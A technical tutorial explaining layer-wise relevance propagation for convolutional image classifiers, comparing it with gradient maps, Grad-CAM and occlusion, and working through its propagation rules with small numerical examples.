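# Layer-wise relevance propagation for convolutional networks, and the step from relevant pixels to attention areas

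## Convolutional networks and maps of what they respond to

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining the output of a neural network. Given a photograph and a class such as "dog", an image classifier produces a score for that class. LRP works backwards through the network one layer at a time, dividing the score among the neurons in each layer and finally among the pixels of the photograph. The share that a neuron or pixel receives is its relevance. Negative relevance marks a pixel as evidence against the class. The relevance values of all the pixels form an image called the relevance map, usually with red for positive values and blue for negative ones.

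These maps are often scattered and hard to read, so researchers have smoothed them or built regions out of them. The salient relevance map, for example, is made by running a detector of eye-catching areas on the relevance map as if it were a photograph. Researchers disagree about how far any of these pictures shows what a network relied on, and following the dispute takes some knowledge of how a convolutional network computes a score.

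### From photograph to score

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, is a convenient example because its layers are uniform, with almost all of their filters the same small size.

The input photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers. A preprocessing step first subtracts the average colour of the training photographs from every pixel, so a pixel value of zero represents that average colour, not black. This matters for several of the methods below.

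The first layer has 64 filters. A filter is a small block of weights, in this case 3 × 3 positions times three colours, or 27 weights. Laid over a patch of the photograph, it multiplies each of the 27 numbers there by the matching weight, sums the products and adds a constant, the bias. The same filter slides over every position in the photograph, and its outputs form a grid called a feature map, with high values where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Each entry in the grid is a neuron and its value is the neuron's activation. A function called the ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative value with zero. The whole computation for a neuron *k* fits on one line:

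$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of a neuron in the layer below (or a pixel value, in the first layer), $w_{jk}$ is the weight on the link from *j* to *k*, and $b_k$ is the bias. The product $a_j w_{jk}$, which LRP uses throughout, is the contribution of neuron *j* to neuron *k*.

Filters in the second layer work in the same way, except that each one covers all 64 feature maps from the first layer. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest activation in each 2 × 2 block, which halves the width and height of every map. VGG-16 has five of these stages, each with two or three convolutional layers followed by a pooling layer. Over the five stages, the maps shrink from 224 × 224 positions to 7 × 7, while their number grows from 64 to 512.

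A neuron's receptive field is the part of the photograph that can affect it. In the first layer, this is a 3 × 3 patch. Simonyan and Zisserman point out that two such layers in a row give a 5 × 5 field and three give 7 × 7. Pooling makes the field grow faster. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, it measures 196 × 196 pixels, which is most of the picture, so the grid position of a strong activation there indicates only roughly where in the photograph the cause lies.

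*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) traced strong filter activations in an eight-layer network back to the pixels that produced them. The second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to parts such as dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. But one feature map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background, whatever object stood in front of it. A map of what a network relied on should be able to reveal this kind of response to the background.

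After the last pooling step VGG-16 has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 activations left. These go through three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below. The first two have 4,096 neurons each. The last has 1,000, one for each class in ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that supplied the training data. Its outputs are the logits: the raw scores of the classes, which can be positive or negative. A final function, the softmax, turns the logits $S_c$ into probabilities that sum to one:

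$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Most explanation methods start from the logit instead of the softmax probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) justifies this choice by noting that a class can gain probability merely because other classes' scores fall. If two classes have logits 5 and 3, the first has a probability of about 88%. If the second logit drops to 1, the first class's probability rises to about 98%, although its own logit has not changed and the picture contains no stronger evidence for it.

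Two other networks appear often in this literature. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin. It is smaller than VGG-16, with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights and biases rather than 138 million. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) presented ResNet, which reaches a depth of 152 layers using skip connections. These add the input of a block of layers to its output, so the block computes *F(x) + x* and only has to learn the correction *F(x)*. ResNet also applies batch normalisation after each convolution. *Batch Normalization* (2015) introduced this technique to make training faster by rescaling activations according to their average and spread over the training examples. Skip connections and batch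 normalisation both add steps to the computation of the score, so a method that sends the score backwards has to handle both.

### Accounting for a score

LRP addresses the question of which parts of an input image account for its score for a given class. Two similar questions have different answers.

In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) distinguish what they call sensitivity analysis, the study of how small changes to the image would alter the score, from decomposition, which divides up the score itself. For a network that detects cars, sensitivity analysis addresses "what makes this image more/less a car?", while decomposition addresses "what makes this image a car?"

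The two can rank the same inputs in opposite order, and an example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, makes this easy to see. Suppose that two investments grow over ten years into a total capital of

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

An extra dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, so the second matters more by sensitivity. Suppose someone put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The total comes to $115,000, with $105,000 from the first and $10,000 from the second, so the first matters far more by decomposition. The decomposition explains the balance, while an investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the sensitivities.

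Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed so that the relevances of the pixels add up to the network's score. Montavon and colleagues define the sensitivity of a pixel as the square of the score's derivative with respect to that pixel. The sum of these squares over all pixels measures how steeply the score changes when the image changes slightly, rather than the score itself.

The other related question is what the network responds to in general. To study this, Simonyan and colleagues started with a blank image and adjusted its pixels step by step to make the score for one class as high as possible, with a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting pictures mix several aspects of the class in one image. They can show what the network has learned about the class, but they cannot explain the score of a particular photograph because they are not made from one.

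### Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and occlusion

LRP has several competitors, and most studies of relevance maps compare it with at least some of them.

The gradient map is the simplest of these maps. Simonyan and colleagues took the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and plotted its absolute size, using the largest value across the three colour channels. This sensitivity map discards the derivative's sign, so it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

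Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel:

$$R_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In VGG-16, an input of zero represents the average colour. For the two investments, gradient × input gives exactly the accountant's figures.

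The estimate goes wrong when the score has levelled off. Consider a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the derivative is zero, and gradient × input assigns nothing to the only input there is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to argue for integrated gradients. Their method starts from a baseline image $x'$, normally a black one, fades it in a straight line into the real image, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

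$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of zero, the input now receives the full 1. In general, the shares add up to the image's score minus the baseline's score, so if the baseline's score is near zero, they add up to roughly the image's score. Computing the average takes longer than gradient × input because it requires 20 to 300 gradient computations instead of one.

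Grad-CAM works at the level of feature maps and does not go back to the pixels at all. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ in the last convolutional layer, use that average $\alpha_k^c$ as the weight of the map, add the weighted maps together and drop whatever is negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

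For VGG-16 the result is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, which software enlarges to the size of the photograph. The map is coarse, but the region it highlights depends strongly on the class. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the class "tiger cat" and the dog for the class "boxer".

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The resulting map shows where covering the image lowered that probability. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top label changed to "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed visible. Occlusion is valuable because it measures an actual change in the output, but it is slow, and the result depends on the size of the square. Ancona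 and colleagues found that the map centred on the main subject only with larger squares.

These methods often disagree, even when none of them contains a mistake. With zero investment as the starting point, there is one obvious way to divide the total between the two investments, because the formula is a plain sum. The methods disagree, however, about a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. Given inputs of 1 and 3, it returns 1. Sundararajan and colleagues note that integrated gradients, starting from zero, credits all of this output to the first input, while a method borrowed from the economics of cost-sharing credits half to each. They concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". Occlusion credits each input with the full 1, because setting either to zero reduces the output to zero, so the shares add up to twice the output.

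Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this. Their condition was that, for any group of inputs, the shares add up to the drop in score when the whole group is removed. Gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion of single inputs meet this condition exactly when the model behaves linearly, in which case they agree with one another. A single number per pixel cannot record that two pixels matter only in combination. A deep network therefore has no uniquely correct map to judge the others against, and anyone testing a map must first choose which property of the network it should match.

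### Saliency and attention

"Saliency" has two meanings in this literature. In vision science, it is the quality that makes part of a scene attract a person's gaze, and researchers test their models of it against recordings of eye movements. In machine learning, "saliency map" came to mean a picture of which pixels matter to a model's output, after Simonyan and colleagues used the term for their gradient map. A bright red sign at the edge of a photograph may attract a viewer's gaze but have no effect on the model's score for "dog". The salient relevance map combines the two senses by applying a detector of visual saliency to a map of the pixels that matter to the model's output.

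The word "attention" has three meanings. It can refer to where a person is looking. It is also the name of a type of layer in transformers, a newer family of networks that has replaced convolutional networks for some image tasks. For each position in the input, such a layer computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet have no attention layers. Third, an "attention area" is a connected region that some method presents as the part of the image the network relied on. Attention areas are unrelated to attention layers, and calling a region an attention area does not show that the network used it.

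## How relevance is passed back from the output to the pixels

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP for neural networks and for "bag of words" classifiers, an older type that describes a picture by how often certain local patterns occur in it. The paper defines LRP as a set of constraints rather than a formula, so any procedure that satisfies them counts as LRP.

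### Conservation and messages

The main constraint, conservation, is that the relevance in every layer must sum to the class score $S_c$.

$$S_c = \dots = \sum_j R_j = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_p R_p$$

Here *j* indexes the neurons of one layer, *i* those of the layer below, and *p* the pixels. Montavon and colleagues compare the conservation of relevance to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out, so the current is the same at both ends of the circuit.

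To meet the constraint, Bach and colleagues split the relevance of each neuron into messages. The message $R_{i\leftarrow j}$ is the part of neuron *j*'s relevance that goes to neuron *i* in the layer below. Messages have to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

Under the first condition, the messages a neuron sends to the layer below sum to its relevance, and under the second, its relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from the layer above. The sum of all messages between two layers is therefore the total relevance of each layer, so the two totals are equal.

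Nothing so far fixes the size of a message. The natural choice is to make it proportional to the neuron's contribution, which gives the basic rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

The numerator is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, and the denominator is the sum of the contributions to *j* from all neurons *k* in the lower layer. A neuron that supplied 30% of the sum gets 30% of *j*'s relevance. Because contributions can be negative, a share can be negative or larger than 100%.

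The sum for neuron *j* also includes its bias. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues treat the bias as an extra neuron in the lower layer, with an activation of 1 and a weight of $b_j$. The denominator is then $z_j$, the value of neuron *j* before the ReLU. The bias takes the share $b_j/z_j$ of the relevance, and this share stops there because a bias receives no input from the pixels. Bach and colleagues give the rule both with and without the bias in the denominator, and the choice affects the result.

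### The backward pass

For one photograph and one class, the computation goes as follows.

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the activations of every layer.
2. Give the output neuron of the chosen class a relevance equal to its logit, and give every other output neuron zero.
3. Divide the relevance of each neuron *j* in the upper layer by its sum: $s_j = R_j / z_j$.
4. For each neuron *i* in the layer below, multiply every $s_j$ by the weight between the two neurons and add up the results: $c_i = \sum_j w_{ij} s_j$.
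5. Multiply by the activation: $R_i = a_i c_i$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 one layer further down until the pixels are reached, then add the red, green and blue relevances of each pixel to get one number per pixel.

Relevance propagation needs no separate step for the ReLU. A neuron that the ReLU set to zero contributed nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and passes none back.

A convolution follows the same steps with fewer connections. In VGG-16, a neuron in the second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs and divides its relevance among them. Each first-layer neuron away from the edges of the picture collects messages from 576 second-layer neurons, because nine positions of each of the 64 filters cover it. Montavon and colleagues point out that step 4 is the operation software libraries already use to send gradients back through a convolution, so programmers can reuse the existing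 routine.

For max pooling, which VGG-16 uses, Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to the neuron with the largest activation in the block, while Montavon and colleagues recommend dividing it in proportion to the activations. With activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the first neuron gets all the relevance under the first method and 40% under the second. With the proportional method, the map does not change abruptly when two activations in a block change places. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the basic rule covers it.

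After training, batch normalisation is a multiplication and an addition, so Samek and colleagues merge it into the neighbouring convolution before the backward pass. A skip connection in a ResNet amounts to a neuron with two weights of 1.

Computing one map takes about as much work as one backward pass in training. For scale, classifying a single picture with VGG-16 takes 15.5 billion multiply-and-add operations. Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can produce hundreds of explanations per second. Occlusion needs a new forward pass for every position of the grey square. But LRP needs access to the weights and activations, and someone has to decide how to treat each type of layer.

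### A worked example

As an example, a network with two hidden neurons and no biases receives an image with two pixels, whose values are 1 and 2. The first hidden neuron has weights (1, 1), the second has weights (2, −0.5), and the output is the first neuron's value minus the second's.

$$h_1 = 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 = 3 \qquad h_2 = 2\cdot 1 - 0.5\cdot 2 = 1 \qquad S = h_1 - h_2 = 2$$

The output neuron starts with a relevance of 2. Its inputs contributed 3 and −1, which sum to 2, so the hidden neurons receive (3/2) × 2 = 3 and (−1/2) × 2 = −1. Each hidden neuron then divides its relevance between the pixels:

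| | From hidden neuron 1 | From hidden neuron 2 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | (1/3) × 3 = 1 | (2/1) × (−1) = −2 | −1 |
| Pixel 2 | (2/3) × 3 = 2 | (−1/1) × (−1) = 1 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The columns add up to the relevances of the hidden neurons, and the pixel relevances of −1 and 3 add up to the score of 2.

Gradient × input gives the same numbers. Both hidden neurons are active, so for pictures close to this one the network computes

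$$S = (x_1 + x_2) - (2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = -x_1 + 1.5\,x_2$$

The derivatives are −1 and 1.5. Multiplied by the pixel values 1 and 2, they give −1 and 3.

### Why the basic rule equals gradient × input

The match is no accident of the chosen weights. Shrikumar and colleagues proved that it holds for every ReLU network, provided that the denominators include the biases. The proof goes down through the layers and shows that in each of them

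$$R_i = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

This is true at the output because the relevance of the output neuron is set to $S_c$ and the derivative of $S_c$ with respect to itself is 1.

Now suppose it is true for the neurons *j* of some layer, so that $R_j = a_j \cdot \partial S_c/\partial a_j$. An inactive neuron has an activation of zero and therefore no relevance, and since its ReLU is flat, no gradient flows through it either. For an active neuron the ReLU changes nothing, so $a_j = z_j$, and dividing the relevance by $z_j$ in step 3 leaves just the derivative $\partial S_c/\partial a_j$. Steps 4 and 5 then give

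$$R_i = a_i \sum_{j\ \text{active}} w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = a_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_i}$$

The last equality is the chain rule. The equation therefore also holds one layer down, and so on to the pixels, where $a_i$ is the pixel value. The argument also holds for max pooling if all the relevance goes to the largest activation, because the gradient does too.

This result was awkward for the early account of LRP. Bach and colleagues had argued that derivatives at the image itself were of no use for their purpose, partly because a function's derivative has no direct relation to its value. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016), a follow-up on normalisation layers, also stresses that LRP uses no gradients. The procedure does work without them, but in a ReLU network without biases the value and the derivatives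 are directly related, because the score is exactly the sum of each pixel's value times its derivative. On such a network, the basic rule is a longer way of computing a map of these products, which any deep-learning library can produce in a line or two of code.

It also inherits the weaknesses of that map. Gradient × input fails on the function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, and a ReLU network can compute this function as

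$$S = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

At *x* = 2 the hidden neurons have values 2 and 1, the score is 1, and the hidden relevances are 2 and −1. The first neuron passes its relevance of 2 to the input. The second neuron's value of 1 is the sum of 2 from the input and −1 from the bias, so it passes −2 to the input and +1 to the bias. The input's total relevance is 0, so its map is blank, and the bias holds the whole score. Relevance is conserved if the bias's share is counted.

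Without the bias in the denominator, the second neuron passes its entire −1 to the input, which ends up with 2 − 1 = 1, the full score. In general, leaving out the biases gives the pixels the whole score, but the basic rule then no longer equals gradient × input. That equality holds when the denominators include the biases, in which case the pixel relevances add up to the score minus the biases' share.

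Ancona and colleagues extended the proof to activation functions other than the ReLU. The basic rule still amounts to a gradient computation, but the ratio of output to input, $f(z)/z$, replaces the derivative at each neuron. Bach and colleagues' network for handwritten digits used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1. For an input of 3, its derivative is about 0.01 while the ratio is about 0.33, so LRP passes relevance through a neuron that would nearly block a gradient. The ratio can also become very large. The sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, is about 0.5 at an input of 0.01, so the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that with this function LRP concentrated relevance on a few pixels and produced no meaningful map.

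In a ReLU network, any information LRP gives beyond the gradient must therefore come from other propagation rules, such as those that treat positive and negative contributions differently. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. Gradient × input correlated at 0.95 with an LRP variant close to the basic rule. The correlation fell to 0.68 when they switched a single layer to a rule that passes on only positive contributions.

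### The ε-rule and the relevance it absorbs

Step 3 divides by $z_j$, which may be close to zero. Suppose a neuron's inputs contributed 5 and −4.99, so that $z_j$ = 0.01. If its relevance is 1, the basic rule sends 500 to one input and −499 to the other. Bach and colleagues therefore added a small positive number ε that pushes the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

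In a ReLU network, dividing by a small $z_j$ is less dangerous than it looks. Under the basic rule, a hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times a derivative, so the relevance shrinks along with $z_j$ and the ratio stays finite. Dividing one tiny number by another is still a numerical problem, but Shrikumar and colleagues note that computing gradient × input directly avoids it.

But ε has a second effect, and this one survives in ReLU networks. For a neuron with positive $z_j$, the messages now add up to

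$$\sum_i R_{i\leftarrow j} = R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j + \varepsilon}{z_j + \varepsilon}\right)$$

Relevance is not fully conserved, because the fraction $b_j/(z_j+\varepsilon)$ of neuron *j*'s relevance goes to its bias and the fraction $\varepsilon/(z_j+\varepsilon)$ is lost. If the bias is negative, its fraction is also negative, so the neuron passes down more relevance than it received. With no bias and ε = 0.1, a neuron with a value of 3 passes on 97% of its relevance, while a neuron with a value of 0.1 passes on only half. Weakly active neurons therefore fade out of the map, and if ε is very large, the whole map fades.

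In the two-pixel network, setting ε = 0.1 changes the relevances of the hidden neurons from 3 and −1 to about 2.857 and −0.952, and those of the pixels from −1 and 3 to about −0.810 and 2.709. The total falls from 2 at the output to 1.905 in the hidden layer and 1.899 at the pixels. The second drop is small because the first hidden neuron loses 0.092 of positive relevance and the second loses 0.087 of negative relevance, and these losses almost cancel. A total close to the score is therefore weak evidence that ε absorbed little relevance.

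People choose ε for its effect on the heatmap as well as for numerical stability. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to classifiers of tissue images, sets ε to 1 in the fully connected layer. Whether 1 is large depends on the typical size of $z_j$ in that layer, so the same value can have quite a different effect in another network.

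### Which score to start from

Step 2 starts from the logit, as is usual. For example, *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes the softmax before LRP begins. However, the review *Recent Advances in Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Magnetic Resonance Imaging* gives a score between 0 and 1 as an example of the starting point, which suggests a probability.

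Under the rules above, each layer's relevance is proportional to the relevance passed down from the layer above, so starting from the probability $P_c$ instead of the logit $S_c$ multiplies the whole map by $P_c/S_c$. The pattern is unchanged if the logit is positive, but red and blue swap places across the map if it is negative, because the factor is then negative.

Explaining the probability properly requires going back through the softmax too, which brings in the logits of all the other classes. It also weakens the map when there is a lot of evidence. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with their method DeepLIFT, which measures contributions relative to a reference input. In their example, a sigmoid turns the sum of two inputs into a probability. If one input is 100 and the other is 0, the first contributes 0.5. If both are 100, each contributes 0.25, even though neither has become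 weaker evidence. If contributions are measured on the sum instead, an input of 100 contributes 100 in both cases.

The logit also has a drawback in that part of it may have nothing to do with the choice between classes. Adding 5 to the logits of all 1,000 classes changes no probability, yet a neuron that raises every logit equally still receives relevance for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by taking each neuron's weights in the last layer and subtracting their average over all classes. Other variants of LRP contrast the classes more directly. Bach and colleagues had in mind a simpler case, a yes-or-no classifier whose score has a natural zero point, where the classifier is completely undecided.

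Each map is also computed for a single class, which can be the predicted class, the correct class if the prediction was wrong, or any other. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, runs the procedure separately for each possible class. Starting from several logits at once would only add their maps together. Suppose the two-pixel network had a second class whose score is the value of hidden neuron 2. Its map would be 2 and −1, so pixel 1 would count for the second class and against the first. The sum of the two maps is 1 and 2, which hides the conflict over pixel 1.

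### Reading negative relevance

Samek and colleagues would expect a classifier of city scenes to assign positive relevance to buildings and cars, and negative relevance to trees or wild animals. Real maps do not always match such expectations; in Bach and colleagues' maps for a bag-of-words classifier of aeroplanes, the tail of the plane consistently had negative relevance.

A pixel's relevance is summed over many routes through the network, so its sign shows only the net effect. In the worked example, pixel 2 gets part of its positive relevance because it inhibits hidden neuron 2, and that neuron lowers the score. Pixel 1 gets +1 by one route and −2 by the other, for a total of −1. A pixel that received +50 and −50 would have zero relevance, the same as a pixel that the network ignores.

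Removing a pixel can change the score by a different amount than its relevance suggests. In the worked example, pixel 1 has a relevance of −1, but setting it to zero does not raise the score by 1. Hidden neuron 1 falls from 3 to 2, hidden neuron 2 falls from 1 to 0, and the score stays at 2. Halving pixel 1 raises the score to 2.5, but hidden neuron 2 then switches off, and any further reduction lowers the score again. Negative relevance under the basic rule describes the network with its current neurons active, and a large change to the picture may activate a different set. For pixel 2, the relevance does match the effect of removal, because setting the pixel to zero lowers the score by 3, to −1.

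The basic rule multiplies by the pixel's value, so a pixel with a value of exactly zero receives no relevance, even if it is evidence for the output. In VGG-16, pixels of average colour have this value. Bach and colleagues observe that part of the evidence for a handwritten "1" is the absence of the horizontal bar that would make it a "7". Blank paper can receive relevance only if its value isn't zero, and in their first digit experiment it was nonzero only because they had subtracted the average from the data.

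### Many maps with the same sum

Conservation constrains the pixel relevances only weakly, because for a VGG-16 input image it is a single equation with 150,528 unknowns. Bach and colleagues warn that it guarantees neither a unique relevance map nor a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The relevances sum to the score, as conservation requires, but they all have the same sign as the score, so the map can never show evidence against a positive score.

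This rule, applied layer by layer to the two-pixel network, gives the hidden neurons relevances of 1.5 and 0.5 and the pixels about 0.83 and 1.17. An even cruder rule splits relevance equally among all inputs and gives each pixel 1. Both maps conserve relevance exactly in every layer, as the map of −1 and 3 does, but they show pixel 1 as evidence for the class, while the map of −1 and 3 shows it as evidence against.

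Bach and colleagues also suggest that when a neuron's sum and relevance are both positive, an input with a larger positive contribution should never receive less relevance than one with a smaller positive contribution. This constraint does not single out one rule either, because the absolute-value rule and the equal split both satisfy it. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, accept that a good decomposition has to meet other criteria too, such as the ratio of positive to negative relevance and how well a pixel's relevance matches its effect on the score.

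## The choice of rule for each layer

Conservation does not determine the propagation rule, and in a ReLU network the basic rule only reproduces gradient × input. People who use LRP therefore choose from a handful of other rules, usually different ones for different parts of the network. Most of these rules are meant to handle neurons whose positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

### The αβ-rule and the z⁺-rule

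The αβ-rule, which Bach and colleagues proposed alongside the ε-rule, divides a neuron's relevance among its positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+} - \beta\,\frac{a_i w_{ij}^-}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^-}\right) R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and $w^-$ is the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise. Montavon and colleagues require α − β = 1, which conserves the total relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs that excited the neuron share 200% of its relevance and the inputs that inhibited it share −100%. In some papers, β has a plus sign in front of it and the constraint is α + β = 1, so the same setting is written as α = 2, β = −1.

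Each denominator in the αβ-rule contains contributions of one sign only, so its terms cannot cancel, and the messages stay within α and β times the neuron's relevance. However, the split ignores how strong the inhibition was. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with contributions of +5 and −0.01 passes on 200% and −100% of its relevance, the same as a neuron with +5 and −4.9. If a neuron has no negative contributions, no input can receive the −100%, so the neuron passes on twice its relevance unless the implementation handles this case separately.

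With α = 1 and β = 0, the formula reduces to the z⁺-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}^+}\, R_j$$

With α = 1, inhibiting inputs receive no relevance, and a positive score produces a map without negative values. Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule as the default for hidden layers and suggest α = 2 where the map is too diffuse or the user needs negative relevance. They report that α = 2 worked well on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, while α = 1 was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet.

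The αβ-rule also assumes positive activations, but a logit can be negative. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, warn that a negative logit can reverse the sign of the whole map. Suppose a logit of −2 is the sum of contributions of +3 and −5. The basic rule returns +3 and −5, whereas the z⁺-rule assigns −2 to the input that raised the logit and 0 to the input that lowered it.

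Another weakness of the z⁺-rule is that it ignores how much the positive and negative contributions to a neuron cancel. *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network of two inputs, both equal to 1, and two hidden neurons whose values add up to the score. The first hidden neuron receives 2 − 1 = 1 and the second receives −5 + 6 = 1. The z⁺-rule gives each input half of the relevance, as it would if the second neuron had received −1 + 2. The paper's alternative rule divides each positive contribution by the absolute value of the neuron's full sum, which gives the first input 25% of the relevance and the second 75%.

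That rule does reflect the larger numbers, but it does not conserve relevance. It also still assigns positive relevance to the first input, even though setting this input to zero would raise the score from 2 to 6, because the second hidden neuron would no longer be inhibited.

### The γ-rule

The γ-rule keeps negative contributions but gives extra weight to positive ones:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_k a_k\,(w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j$$

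The γ-rule equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. For an active neuron without a bias, the extra weight on positive contributions also keeps the denominator away from zero. Even when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the positive messages add up to at most (1 + γ)/γ times the neuron's relevance, and the negative ones to at most 1/γ times in magnitude. These limits are 5 and 4 for the common setting γ = 0.25, but 101 and 100 for γ = 0.01, so a very small γ does little to keep the messages from becoming large.

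The user still has to choose γ, which has no natural scale. The formula also assumes that inputs are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. When an input is negative, a negative weight produces a positive contribution, which the rule does not strengthen.

### Rules for the first layer

Pixels are a special case because they can be negative once the average colour has gone. The bounded-pixel rule, or z^B-rule, uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i \le 0$ and $h_i \ge 0$:

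$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_k q_{kj}}\, R_j \qquad\text{with}\qquad q_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\,w_{ij}^+ + (h_i - x_i)\,|w_{ij}^-|$$

For a positive weight, the numerator is the weight times the pixel's distance from its lowest value. For a negative weight, it is the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from its highest value, so the numerator is never negative in either case. A pixel of exactly average colour, which gets no relevance under the basic rule, can now receive some. If pixel values range from −2 to 2 and the weight is 1, for example, its numerator is 2. But the first layer can no longer show that one pixel raised a neuron's activation while its neighbour lowered it.

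The flat rule divides a neuron's relevance equally among its *n* inputs, giving each $R_j/n$ regardless of weights or pixel values. In the first layer, this spreads relevance evenly over a small patch. Kohlbrenner and colleagues note that the map then no longer depends on where the zero point of the pixel scale lies. If the flat rule is used in more of the lower layers, the patches grow, and the map shows a general region rather than fur or edges. The rule loses all detail inside a patch, and in a fully connected layer, where every neuron has the same inputs, it would give all those inputs the same relevance.

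### One neuron under each rule

The differences between the rules are easiest to see on a single neuron without a bias. Suppose its two inputs contribute +5 and −4.9, giving an activation of 0.1, and that its relevance is also 0.1.

| Rule | To the +5 input | To the −4.9 input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5 | −4.9 | 0.1 |
| ε = 0.1 | 2.5 | −2.45 | 0.05 |
| γ = 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.36 | 0.1 |
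| α = 2, β = 1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| z⁺ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| z^B | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Flat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

In the z^B row, the inputs are assumed to be two pixels, each with a value of 1 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the weights are 5 and −4.9.

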